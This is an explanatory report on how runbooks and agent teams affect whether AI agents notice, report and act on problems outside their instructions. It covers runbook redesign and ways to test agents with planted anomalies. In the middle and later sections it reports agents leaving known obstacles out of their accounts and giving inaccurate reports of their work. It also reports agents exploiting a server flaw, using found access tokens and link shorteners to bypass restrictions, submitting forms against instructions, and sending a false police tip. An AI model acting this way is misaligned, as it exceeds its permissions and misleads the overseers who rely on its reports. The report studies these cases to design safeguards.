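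Agents often responded when something seemed wrong, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of the 34 responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one, much as the chess players kept looking at the same squares.

These figures cover only failures, so, like accident reports, they leave out any agent that noticed the contradiction and recovered.

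### A narrow task and an open one

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) comes closest to testing the same model with and without a script. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a small growth in the lung (a nodule) and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. Some prompts asked the model for all clinically significant findings, and others asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

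With the open request, the models reported the dangerous finding essentially every time. The request about the nodule gave very different results:

| Model | Usable scenarios | Reported the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 24 | 0–9% |
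| Claude Opus 4.8 | up to 24 | 83–96% |

The ranges for the last two models include results from a stricter request to report only the nodule. Every model in the first four rows followed that request and omitted the dangerous finding in all 64 scenarios. Opus 4.8 usually mentioned the finding anyway, and in one answer it wrote that it couldn't "ethically ignore" the collapsed lung.

GPT-4o completed the assigned nodule work-up in 88% of the scenarios and left out the dangerous finding in 80% while doing so. A hospital that tested it only on nodules would have been satisfied with its performance and missed the omissions.

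The models probably did take in the finding, which was written out in the scenario. Their answers were also much shorter when the request was narrow, averaging 189 characters for a single question about the nodule and 1,770 for the open request. Almost none of the single-question answers mentioned the danger. As Shin added more nodule questions, the answers grew longer, and the share of Haiku 4.5's answers that mentioned the danger rose from zero to 88%. The OpenAI models' answers still never mentioned it. Shin concludes that a narrow request limits what a model treats as belonging in its answer. A second model that reread the scenarios with an open question recovered every omission in a set of 24.

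Shin found a similar effect with images. He added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when he asked it to describe everything. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time while counting, close to the share of Simons and Chabris's viewers who saw the gorilla. Shin doubts that the cause is the same, since these models don't have the limit on attention that people do.

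The comparison probably overstates how much a script reduces reporting of unlisted problems. Asking for "all clinically significant findings" is itself an instruction to look for them, and an agent without a runbook wouldn't necessarily get that instruction. A vaguer request, such as "look at this scan", might have produced results in between. Shin also relied on language models to judge the answers, with spot checks of his own. Still, many runbook steps resemble his narrow request, and the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 is large enough that a team can't assume a capable model will mention problems outside its instructions.

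### Noticing without reporting

Supervisors often read only an agent's final message. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, its two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

In a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls the problems that the models left out of their accounts "known obstacles", so the models had apparently noticed them. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which also suggests that the models were failing to report problems rather than failing to notice them. A test based only on the final message would have counted these cases as failures to notice.

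This kind of omission matters for runbooks. If a backup procedure calls for copying five files and one is missing, an agent could copy the other four and report that the backup is done, leaving whoever reads the report no reason to check further.

OpenAI had already held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it reported on its work. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. So an agent can depart too freely from its instructions and still fail to mention what it found. Following instructions more strictly would address only the first problem.

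*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a way to score noticing and reporting separately. The researchers gave coding agents programming problems, some with defective tests. A reviewing model read each agent's private reasoning for signs that it had recognized a defect, and the final answer got the same kind of review. The reviewer didn't know whether there was a defect or what it was. Working around a defect didn't count as recognizing it. This distinction is useful because an agent may try something else after an error without knowing what went wrong.

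Agents do sometimes report problems that nobody asked about. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), agents doing research found several mistakes in the setup their human operator had given them. Two reported that a program for checking their work crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. Another noticed that two supposedly different test files were identical. These are anecdotes, without a count of the mistakes that agents missed, and research tasks may encourage such reports more than a runbook does.

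An agent that reports a problem may still not act on it. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol had to move files to a new storage location and leave pointers to them. Its standing notes contained false claims about its past mistakes and an instruction to aim the pointers at an old folder if nobody had confirmed its work. The work order and the storage policy both listed the new location as the correct one.

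The researchers ran the model in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. In both, it worked out that the copies in the old folder were out of date, and in Codex it explicitly reported this. Both times it still followed the notes and pointed everything to the outdated copies. The case shows that a model can correctly identify and report a problem, yet still carry out the written instruction that causes the damage. Because the researchers selected this case, it can't show how common the behavior is.

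### Problems that teams of agents ignore

Large jobs often go to teams of agents in which each agent has a narrow assignment and no one is responsible for the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which each wrote one part.

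One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of those cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

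Teams of agents wrote less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well.

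Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. They had a model read the records and mark whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any found that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. When teams found harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or passed it on.

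The researchers then estimated how much of the single agents' advantage remained after accounting for these behaviors:

| Behavior accounted for | Remaining advantage of single agents |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing the complete program | 18.4 |
| Testing, and discovering harm | 16.8 |
| Testing, discovering harm, and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

Together the three behaviors account for 84% of the gap, but more than half of the gap disappears only when the researchers add the behavior in the last row. The teams' main weakness therefore seems to have been in acting on problems. The split is rough, though, because it depends on the order in which the researchers added the behaviors, and an agent can try to fix only what it has found. The model that marked the records also had access to the outcome of each run. It had instructions to rely only on quotations from the records, but the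 outcomes could still have influenced its marking. On the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap much less consistently.

A coding agent that stays within its assignment is doing what it was told, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that agents that take on extra work without permission can also cause harm. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification usually closed it. All the teams ran on Anthropic's models, so teams built on other companies' models might divide responsibility differently.

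## Designing automated operations that catch what the runbook omits

Naming a safety lead is one way to keep a team of agents from ignoring a problem outside the runbook. The people in charge can also rewrite the runbook, add another observer, or change what a human sees before approving the work. Researchers have tested few of these measures on such problems, so the evidence for most of them comes from related experiments.

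An invented example shows what each measure could add. Training a large AI model can take weeks on hundreds of chips, and machines break down along the way. The training software therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model that training can continue from. A team gives an AI agent this runbook for restarting a failed job:

1. Confirm that the job has stopped.
2. Find the latest checkpoint.
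3. Restart the job from that checkpoint.
4. Confirm that the job's status is "running".
5. Post "Job restarted" in the team's channel and close the alert.

One night the job crashes because the disk fills up while it is saving a checkpoint. It has saved the model, but not the file that records which training examples it has used. The agent restarts the job, and the output includes the line "no data position found, starting from the beginning". The status changes to "running", and the agent closes the alert.

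Every step has succeeded, but the job is now repeating examples the model has already seen. This lowers its loss, a measure of prediction errors, from 2.10 to 2.02, so anyone glancing at the graph would think training was going well. The repetition could leave the team with a worse model, and the job will crash again when it next tries to save a checkpoint.

### Explaining the steps

Ockerman and Pritchett list 13 kinds of procedure context. Four of them are particularly useful here, because they help a worker judge whether the procedure fits the situation:

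| Kind of context | Entry in the revised runbook |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the procedure | Continue the training run as if it had never stopped, using each example once |
| Reason for each step | Use the latest checkpoint, because going back further wastes computing time |
| Limits of validity | Use this runbook only when a machine has failed |
| Whether a step is an order or a guide | Order: never delete a checkpoint. Guide: look through the recent logs for other signs of trouble |

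The other nine mostly help the worker keep track of the task. They are the conditions for starting, the points where the procedure branches, the worker's current place, the previous steps, the following steps, the reason for the order, whether a step is necessary, whether the worker can undo it, and any time limits.

An agent with the original runbook could reasonably assume that its purpose was to get the job running. The line about starting from the beginning fits that purpose but conflicts with using each example once. The reason for step 2 also helps the agent see what it would lose by going back to an older checkpoint. Avoiding the repeated data is well worth a few hours of computing.

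The statement of purpose is probably the most valuable of the four, since the author can write it without foreseeing the fault. The limits of validity include only conditions the author thought of.

Marking each step as an order or a guide is a way to keep people from treating a sample as a complete list. Ockerman and Pritchett suggest a "warning label" for steps that are only guidelines or one item from a larger set. For an order, they suggest that a computer could sound an alert, give the reason, and block the worker from checking off later steps until that one is done. An agent's harness could enforce an order the same way.

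People who write procedures usually know their purpose and limits but don't pass them on, so the main work is writing this information down and keeping it up to date. Too much explanation can also hinder an agent, as the exhaustive Skills did. Ockerman and Pritchett warn that a worker who perceives one fault in a procedure, rightly or wrongly, may distrust the rest of it. Similarly, an agent that finds one outdated reason might ignore a sound step.

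The direct evidence for procedure context comes from studies of people. In Landry's experiments, procedure context reduced pilots' errors, but the pilots still had trouble predicting the consequences of departing from the procedure. The tests of AI agents compared whole Skills with no Skills, so they don't measure how much a statement of purpose adds.

### Expected results and a rule for stopping

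Step 4 of the original runbook checks that the job is running, which is a poor test of whether the restart worked. Maintenance workers at nuclear plants have a similar problem when a procedure tells them to close a valve but doesn't describe what they should see before and after. *Design Guidance for Computer-Based Procedures for Field Workers* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Bly, 2016) recommends stating what condition the worker should find the equipment in and what condition to leave it in. If a worker enters a reading outside the acceptable range, the computer alerts them.

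They also recommend replacing the general button for marking a step complete with one that names the result, such as a closed valve. In their earlier research, such reminders reduced cases where workers marked a step complete without doing it.

The revised runbook could give this expected result: "After 100 training steps, the loss is within 0.03 of its average before the failure." The loss of 2.02 is 0.08 below the old average, so the restart fails the check. The check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because an unexpected improvement is easy to accept without question. Participants in the Halden test of computerized procedures caught the false red Xs but missed the false green check marks.

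Checking the loss also covers more faults than checking for the missing file. It could reveal a damaged checkpoint or the wrong training data, even if the runbook's author had thought of neither. Reactor operators similarly monitor a few critical safety functions that many different accidents would disturb. But some faults don't affect the loss. For example, the restarted job might save its checkpoints in a folder that another team regularly empties.

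Narrower limits catch smaller faults but stop more healthy jobs. Suppose the loss of a healthy restarted job varies around the old average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a fault shifts it by 0.02:

| Limits on either side of the old average | Healthy restarts stopped | Restarts with this fault stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 50% |

An alert does little good if the agent carries on, and agents have often ignored evidence that their work was wrong. The runbook therefore needs a rule that if the expected result doesn't appear, the agent must pause the job, change nothing else, and report the expected and actual results.

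Enforcing this rule in software is safer than relying on the agent to follow it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. A harness that compares the loss with the limits and withholds the next step doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

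Stopping costs money. If the job uses 500 chips at $2 an hour each, a six-hour pause while the engineer sleeps costs $6,000. In other work, stopping may not be possible. A pilot with a failing engine still has to fly the aircraft, so an emergency procedure has to include a safe way to continue.

Oxstrand and colleagues developed their recommendations through three evaluations in training facilities and four field studies, in which workers used the computerized procedures for a couple of months. The results support stating expected results to help workers perform listed steps correctly, but the researchers didn't test whether workers caught more problems outside the procedure. They also found that reminders increased workers' focus on the task at hand, which could be a disadvantage if the problem is elsewhere.

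### An open question at set points

The revised runbook can also include a question with no expected answer. After the restart, the agent has to list anything it can't explain in the output since the failure, and quote the relevant lines. An agent that had skipped the line about the data position would have a reason to go back to it.

The evidence that open questions help is better for AI agents than for people. A vague final question did little to help volunteers searching for hats and animals. But an open question made Engländer and colleagues' agent use the ready-made solution more often, and helped a second model recover what was omitted in Shin's scenarios.

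The timing of the question may matter. Engländer and colleagues asked theirs at the moment the useful file appeared. A runbook's author can't do that for an unknown anomaly, but can put the question after the steps that produce the most new information, such as the restart, and again before the agent closes the alert.

The wording of the question probably matters too. "Is everything normal?" is easy to answer with a quick yes, much as pilots sometimes answer "Closed" without looking at the doors. Asking for quotations from the output makes the agent look at it again and lets an engineer judge whether the agent's explanation is right.

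The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose agents restart 1,000 jobs a month, and 20 of them have a real anomaly outside the runbook. The question leads agents to report 12 of these, along with something harmless in 5% of the other 980 restarts. Engineers get 61 reports, and about one in five is real. At ten minutes each, the reports take about ten hours a month, or 51 minutes for every real anomaly reported. That's worth it if an anomaly can waste a week of training, but not if most anomalies do little damage. Engineers may also start to skim the reports if four out of five are false alarms.

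### An observer who doesn't run the script

Someone who isn't carrying out the steps may find it easier to notice when they don't fit the situation. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry added such a person to each control-room crew, a shift technical adviser who was supposed to contribute engineering expertise and an independent view of any accident.

Massaiu writes that the role has fallen short of these aims. He cites interviews at nine plants, published in 1984, and later studies in the Halden simulator. In emergencies, advisers often helped the crew comply with the procedures when they should have been analyzing the situation independently.

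He doesn't explain why this happened. One plausible reason is that an adviser who knows the procedures can always find something useful to do by checking the next step, while an independent analysis takes longer and may turn up nothing. An adviser could still help. In the 1994 study, the technical adviser suggested how a crew could stop repeatedly turning the same pumps off and on.

For the training job, the observer could be a second agent that receives the logs, the loss graph and the purpose of the restart, but not the steps. It would judge whether the run is continuing as if it had never stopped. Without the steps, it can't end up only checking whether the first agent completed them. It should also report directly to a human, so the first agent can't dismiss its concerns.

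The value of an observer agent depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first agent's. Suppose the first agent misses 30% of anomalies. If the observer misses 30% of those, only 9% of all anomalies get past both. But if the two agents run on the same model and tend to overlook the same things, the observer might miss 80% of what the first agent missed, and 24% would get past both. Using a different model or giving the observer different information could reduce the overlap.

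Anthropic uses automated observers for a narrower purpose. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It wouldn't detect repeated training data, because it checks only for particular kinds of behavior, but a team could connect a broader observer to similar controls.

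Anthropic also ran monitors over the records of recent evaluations and found that the models had made use of several mistakes in how people had set up the testing environments. Reading records afterward can't prevent the first failure, but it doesn't delay jobs, and it can find problems that nobody thought to block.

Some evidence from both people and AI models supports using a separate observer. An important caution is that reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' agent teams didn't reliably help. Each reviewer had to approve one piece of work, which may have narrowed its attention in the same way as that of the agent that wrote it.

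### A named owner

Suppose one agent manages storage, another restarts jobs and a third prepares the training data. The storage agent sees that the disk is full, and the restart agent sees that the data position is missing. Each could reasonably conclude that another agent is responsible for the training run.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested several ways to assign responsibility in their teams. In one, the manager made one of the eight coding agents the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document describing the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work.

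This table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. In one task, the score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the other it was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
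| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the lead more than closed the gap with a single agent. It apparently worked by getting someone to test the complete program, find the harm and try to fix it, since these behaviors accounted for 76% of its benefit but only 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, which would explain why the two measures worked better together.

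The averages don't show how widely the effect of a lead varied between models. A lead raised the share of sepsis cases that were caught by 79 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, but made no difference with Claude Opus 4.1. It also did little on the news task unless the team had the document.

Telling all eight agents that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did requiring them to pass any concern to the manager. A reporting rule is of little use if no agent looks at the complete system, and the ordinary agents seldom looked at it.

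In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an ethics lead that had authority over the team and sat outside the normal chain of delegation raised the ethics score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

The safety gains cost money because catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients, at $4,000 each. A lead for the training run would similarly cause more pauses and use more computing time. An agent with permission to change any file can also do more damage if its judgment is wrong.

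The experiment tested only AI agents. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the improvements in safety are good evidence that the arrangements worked on these tasks. However, the tasks didn't involve runbooks, and the agents' instructions included the conflict between the goals, so an owner might be less successful at finding an anomaly that nobody had mentioned.

### What the approver sees

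Many teams require a human to approve an agent's more important actions. If the approval screen shows only five green ticks and a button, the engineer knows just that the agent marked the steps as complete. The restart with the missing data position would look the same as a healthy one.

A better screen would show the loss before and after the failure, the unedited output of the restart, and the contents of the last two checkpoints side by side. The engineer might notice that one checkpoint has one file fewer than the other, even if they don't know what the file is for. Oxstrand and colleagues give a simpler example of a maintenance procedure that displays the previous reading from the same equipment, so the worker doesn't have to search old logs.

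Software should collect this evidence directly from the logs, because an agent that writes its own summary may leave out an obstacle it has detected, as OpenAI's latest models sometimes did. The screen could also show the evidence before the agent's ticks, so that engineers form their own opinion first.

The case for this measure is indirect. The cockpit and control-room experiments suggest that relying on ticks alone is risky, but they don't show that engineers will look carefully at a page of evidence.

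At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 restarts a month would take 50 hours, and a tired engineer may approve the fortieth request of the night without reading it. A team could fully review only the restarts that come close to a limit and a random sample of the rest.

### The revised runbook

Putting these measures together gives the following runbook:

- **Purpose:** Continue the training run as if it had never stopped, using each example once.
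- **Limits:** Use this runbook only when a machine has failed.
- **At every step:** If you don't find the expected result, pause the job, change nothing else, and report what you expected and what you found.

1. Confirm that the job has stopped, and find out why. *Expected: the log names a failed machine.*
2. Find the latest checkpoint. *Expected: it contains the same kinds of files as the one before it.*
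3. Restart the job from that checkpoint. *Order: don't delete or change any checkpoint.*
4. Wait for 100 training steps. *Expected: the loss is within 0.03 of its average before the failure.*
5. Quote anything in the output since the failure that you can't explain.
6. Ask the owner of the training run to review the evidence and close the alert.

On the night of the full disk, the agent would stop at step 1 because the log lists the full disk as the cause. If the log gave no cause and the agent wrongly assumed that a machine had failed, it should stop at step 2 because the file is missing. If it overlooked that too, the check at step 4 would fail because of the loss. A separate observer that isn't part of the runbook could work alongside it.

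The revision takes longer to run, and somebody has to maintain the limits. It would still miss a fault that left the files, the loss and the output looking normal, such as a security setting that had reverted to its default.

It also gives the agent more reasons to intervene. An agent that knows the disk is full may think it can simply delete some old checkpoints and carry on.

### Wide freedom to report, narrow freedom to act

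AI agents have sometimes been too resourceful in getting past obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

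According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic attributes most of this behavior to persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server that nobody had told it to look for, and used it without permission to run commands there and finish its calculations.

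Teams need agents to find and report such flaws, so it makes more sense to set different standards for reporting a problem and for acting on it than to make agents less observant.

A false report usually costs a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a mistaken action can cause damage that nobody can reverse. The formula for an engineer weighing blame applies here too, with *B* as the gain from being right and *C* as the cost of being wrong. A step is worthwhile on average when the chance of being right exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose an agent thinks that the full disk will ruin the night's training:

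| Response | Gain if right | Cost if wrong | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the full disk | $10,000 | $20 | 0.2% |
| Delete old checkpoints | $10,000 | $50,000 | 83% |

An agent that is 60% sure should therefore report the problem and leave the checkpoints alone. Reporting first matters even more if the agent is overconfident, because an engineer can correct a mistaken report before anything happens.

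Automated agents also need limits on where they send reports. While working on example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content and saw no sign that it meant to deceive anyone. But sending a message to the police has consequences, even if the message is only a report. An agent can be free to report on any subject but only to one place, such as the team's own channel.

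Haiku's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions, like an inspection checklist, covers only some cases because its author can't foresee everything an agent might try. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything the author forgot stays off limits. The restart agent could have permission to read the job's logs, restart and pause the job, and write to one channel, but not to delete files.

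An agent that is free to look for problems should also stay within the access the team has granted. In two of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found on government websites to read data normally available only for a fee. It changed nothing, but it still bypassed a restriction.

This approach seems to conflict with the results from agent teams, where the lead with permission to change any file helped and the rule to pass concerns to the manager didn't. But the lead was also responsible for checking the whole system, which may have mattered more than the permission. The lead also worked on an unfinished program in a shared folder, where mistakes did little harm. A live training run needs someone with the same broad responsibility but tighter limits on what they can change without approval. When the agent reports a problem instead of fixing it, someone also has to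 be available to act on the report.

### Judgment when instructions run out

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026, and it now gives agents more room for judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment when they have no instructions, but should stay true to what people want and accept human oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should understand what people intend, not simply follow instructions literally.

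The restart agent would then treat "get the job running" as a way to produce a good model, and might question the repeated data even with the original runbook. This is like telling a worker the purpose of a procedure, except that the model may have to infer the purpose itself.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also includes clearer guidance on authorization and side effects, and explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In the revision's example about comparing job offers, the model may use preferences the person mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. An agent could do the same by stating in its report that it assumed the team wanted to use each example once.

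General principles help less when they conflict. Suppose the old checkpoints are almost certainly useless, the engineer isn't answering at three in the morning, and idle chips are costing $1,000 an hour. The team's broader aims favor deleting the checkpoints, but nobody has authorized it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes many of the spec's new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Whoever writes the runbook can settle this case in advance by forbidding the deletion or naming a folder that the agent may empty.

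OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, so a team can't rely on the document to replace limits on access.

### The case for strict scripts

Strict adherence has advantages that don't show up in a test of one agent on one anomaly. An engineer woken by an alert can tell what state the system should be in, because the agent has done only the listed steps. Ockerman and Pritchett recommend following a procedure exactly when it coordinates several people, as in air traffic control, because each person relies on the others to do what they expect. The same applies when several agents share a disk.

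A company may also run hundreds of copies of the same agent. A human operator who wrongly decides that old checkpoints are useless deletes one team's work, but if the model tends to make the same mistake, its copies could delete checkpoints across the company before anyone notices.

Following a procedure strictly can reveal its faults. Ockerman and Pritchett point out that organizations often overlook bad procedures because skilled workers compensate for them. Suppose step 2 of the runbook names the wrong folder. A flexible agent finds the right one, so the mistake stays in the runbook until a less capable agent follows it. A strict agent fails the first time, and someone corrects the step. Flexible agents can expose such mistakes too, but only if they report every departure from the runbook.

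An ordinary program may be better than an AI agent for handling a common failure that the team understands well. The program can restart the job, compare the files and check the loss, and it will never delete a checkpoint unless it was written to do so. If one of those checks fails, the team can call in an agent that is allowed to investigate and report but not to change anything.

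## Testing with planted anomalies

None of the main agent benchmarks tests the same agent on an off-script anomaly both with and without a runbook, so a team that wants to know how its runbook affects an agent's ability to notice such anomalies has to run that test itself. For the restart runbook, the team needs a copy of the training job on a few spare chips. It can plant an anomaly by deleting the data-position file from the latest checkpoint, and keep the file in place for a healthy restart to compare against.

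### Four kinds of run

Half the operators get the runbook, and the other half get only its goal, with the same tools and access. Within each half, some jobs are missing the file and others are healthy. The team should assign operators to these four conditions at random. The team also shouldn't tell operators without the runbook to look for problems, because the test would then partly measure the effect of that instruction.

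The team scores every run on the listed steps, as the medical trials did, and scores the runs with an anomaly on three more things:

| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator mentions that the data position is missing |
| Interpreting | The operator concludes that the job will repeat its examples |
| Acting | The operator pauses the job or reports the problem |
| Errors on listed steps | The operator restarts from the wrong checkpoint |

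Noticing is the hardest to score. A person can answer a forced-choice question afterward, such as which of two lines appeared in the output. An agent can reread the log before answering, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it noticed the line during the run. The agent's trace is better evidence, though an agent may notice a line without mentioning it.

Fosshage's experiment in *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* shows why the choice of anomalies matters. Twenty-four people watched an assembler build two Lego models, each with seven deliberate mistakes, and had to speak up when they saw one. Each person had a checklist for only one model, and Fosshage varied which model came first and which had the checklist.

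The checklist had only a limited effect, but some mistakes were much easier to catch than others. All 24 people caught three of them, while only two people (8%) caught one piece with the wrong markings. If a team used an easy anomaly with the runbook and a hard one without it, the difference between the anomalies could easily hide the runbook's effect. Each anomaly should therefore appear equally often with and without the runbook. The team also needs many different anomalies, since running an agent 300 times on the missing file measures only how well it handles missing files.

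Fosshage's checklist described the types of mistake to look for, so the mistakes weren't off-script. A team can keep its anomalies off-script by having someone other than the runbook's author choose them, perhaps from past incidents. Another person, who knows that something is wrong, should then try to find each anomaly with the operator's tools. If that person can't find an anomaly, it isn't observable and doesn't belong in the test.

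### Sensitivity and the threshold for reporting

The hit rate is the share of runs with an anomaly in which the operator reports it. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which the operator reports a problem. A test needs both, because an operator who reported a problem every time would have a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory turns these rates into the same two measures as in the experiments on inattentional blindness, with *z* again standing for a rate's position on a bell curve:

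- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)
- Threshold for reporting: *c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

Sensitivity is again the ability to tell the two kinds of run apart, and the threshold is the earlier measure of bias. Suppose a team tests two runbooks and gets these invented results:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runbook | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
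| Runbook A | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Runbook B | 60% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

For runbook A, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(3%) is −1.88, so the sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.88, or 2.13, almost exactly what it was without a runbook. Operators using runbook A can still tell when something is wrong but report it less readily, whereas those using runbook B report as readily as before but are worse at distinguishing anomalies from normal runs. A team that tested only runs with anomalies would see the reporting rate fall from 80% to 60% with either runbook.

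Runbook A needs a change that makes reporting easier, such as a rule that nobody will be blamed for a false alarm. If that brought the threshold back to 0.2, the hit rate would return to 80%. The same change would work badly for runbook B, because getting its hit rate back to 80% this way would raise false alarms to about 45% of healthy runs.

Runbook B needs something that helps operators see the problem, such as expected results or a second observer. This kind of help would be an inefficient way to fix runbook A, because with the threshold still at 0.8, sensitivity would have to rise from 2.1 to 3.3 to bring the hit rate back to 80%.

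The scores for noticing and acting provide a check on this diagnosis. If runbook A affects only the threshold, operators should often mention the missing file in their notes or reasoning but not report it.

Healthy runs are easy to leave out, but the diagnosis depends on them. With 50 anomalous runs in each condition, the fall in hits from 80% to 60% is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it would probably stand out from chance. With 50 healthy runs in each condition, the fall in false alarms from 10% to 3% is only 1.4 times its standard error, but with 200 it would be 2.9 times.

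A good operator may produce no false alarms, which makes the sensitivity infinite because *z*(0) is minus infinity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common fix, replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of healthy runs. No false alarms in 50 runs becomes 1%, and none in 500 becomes 0.1%. With 80% hits, the sensitivity would be 3.2 in the smaller test and 3.9 in the larger one, even if the operators were equally good. The conditions should therefore have the same number of healthy runs.

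### Rare targets

A test that plants problems in half of the jobs may make people seem more alert than they are in ordinary work. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays had one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so this estimate may be too high. Professional searchers seemed no less affected than novices.

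The shift was greater when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. An engineer who investigates many odd messages and finds them all harmless learns a similar lesson. An AI agent with no memory of earlier runs doesn't learn this from them, so rarity may matter less for agents, but none of these studies tested them.

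A realistic test keeps anomalies rare, so it takes many runs. If anomalies appear in 2% of runs, a team needs 2,500 runs to observe 50 of them. For human operators, planting anomalies in their everyday work may be more practical.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted anomalies. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the FAA was introducing threat image projection, which randomly shows screeners fictional images of guns and other threats and records their responses. The FAA hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener who spots a projected threat learns immediately that it was fictitious, and that screeners with low monthly scores have to take more training.

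Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students, who searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, adding 50 displays with a planted letter raised the students' hit rate on the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, without increasing false alarms. The planted letters appear to have worked mainly by making targets seem more common, since they helped even when students got no feedback on them.

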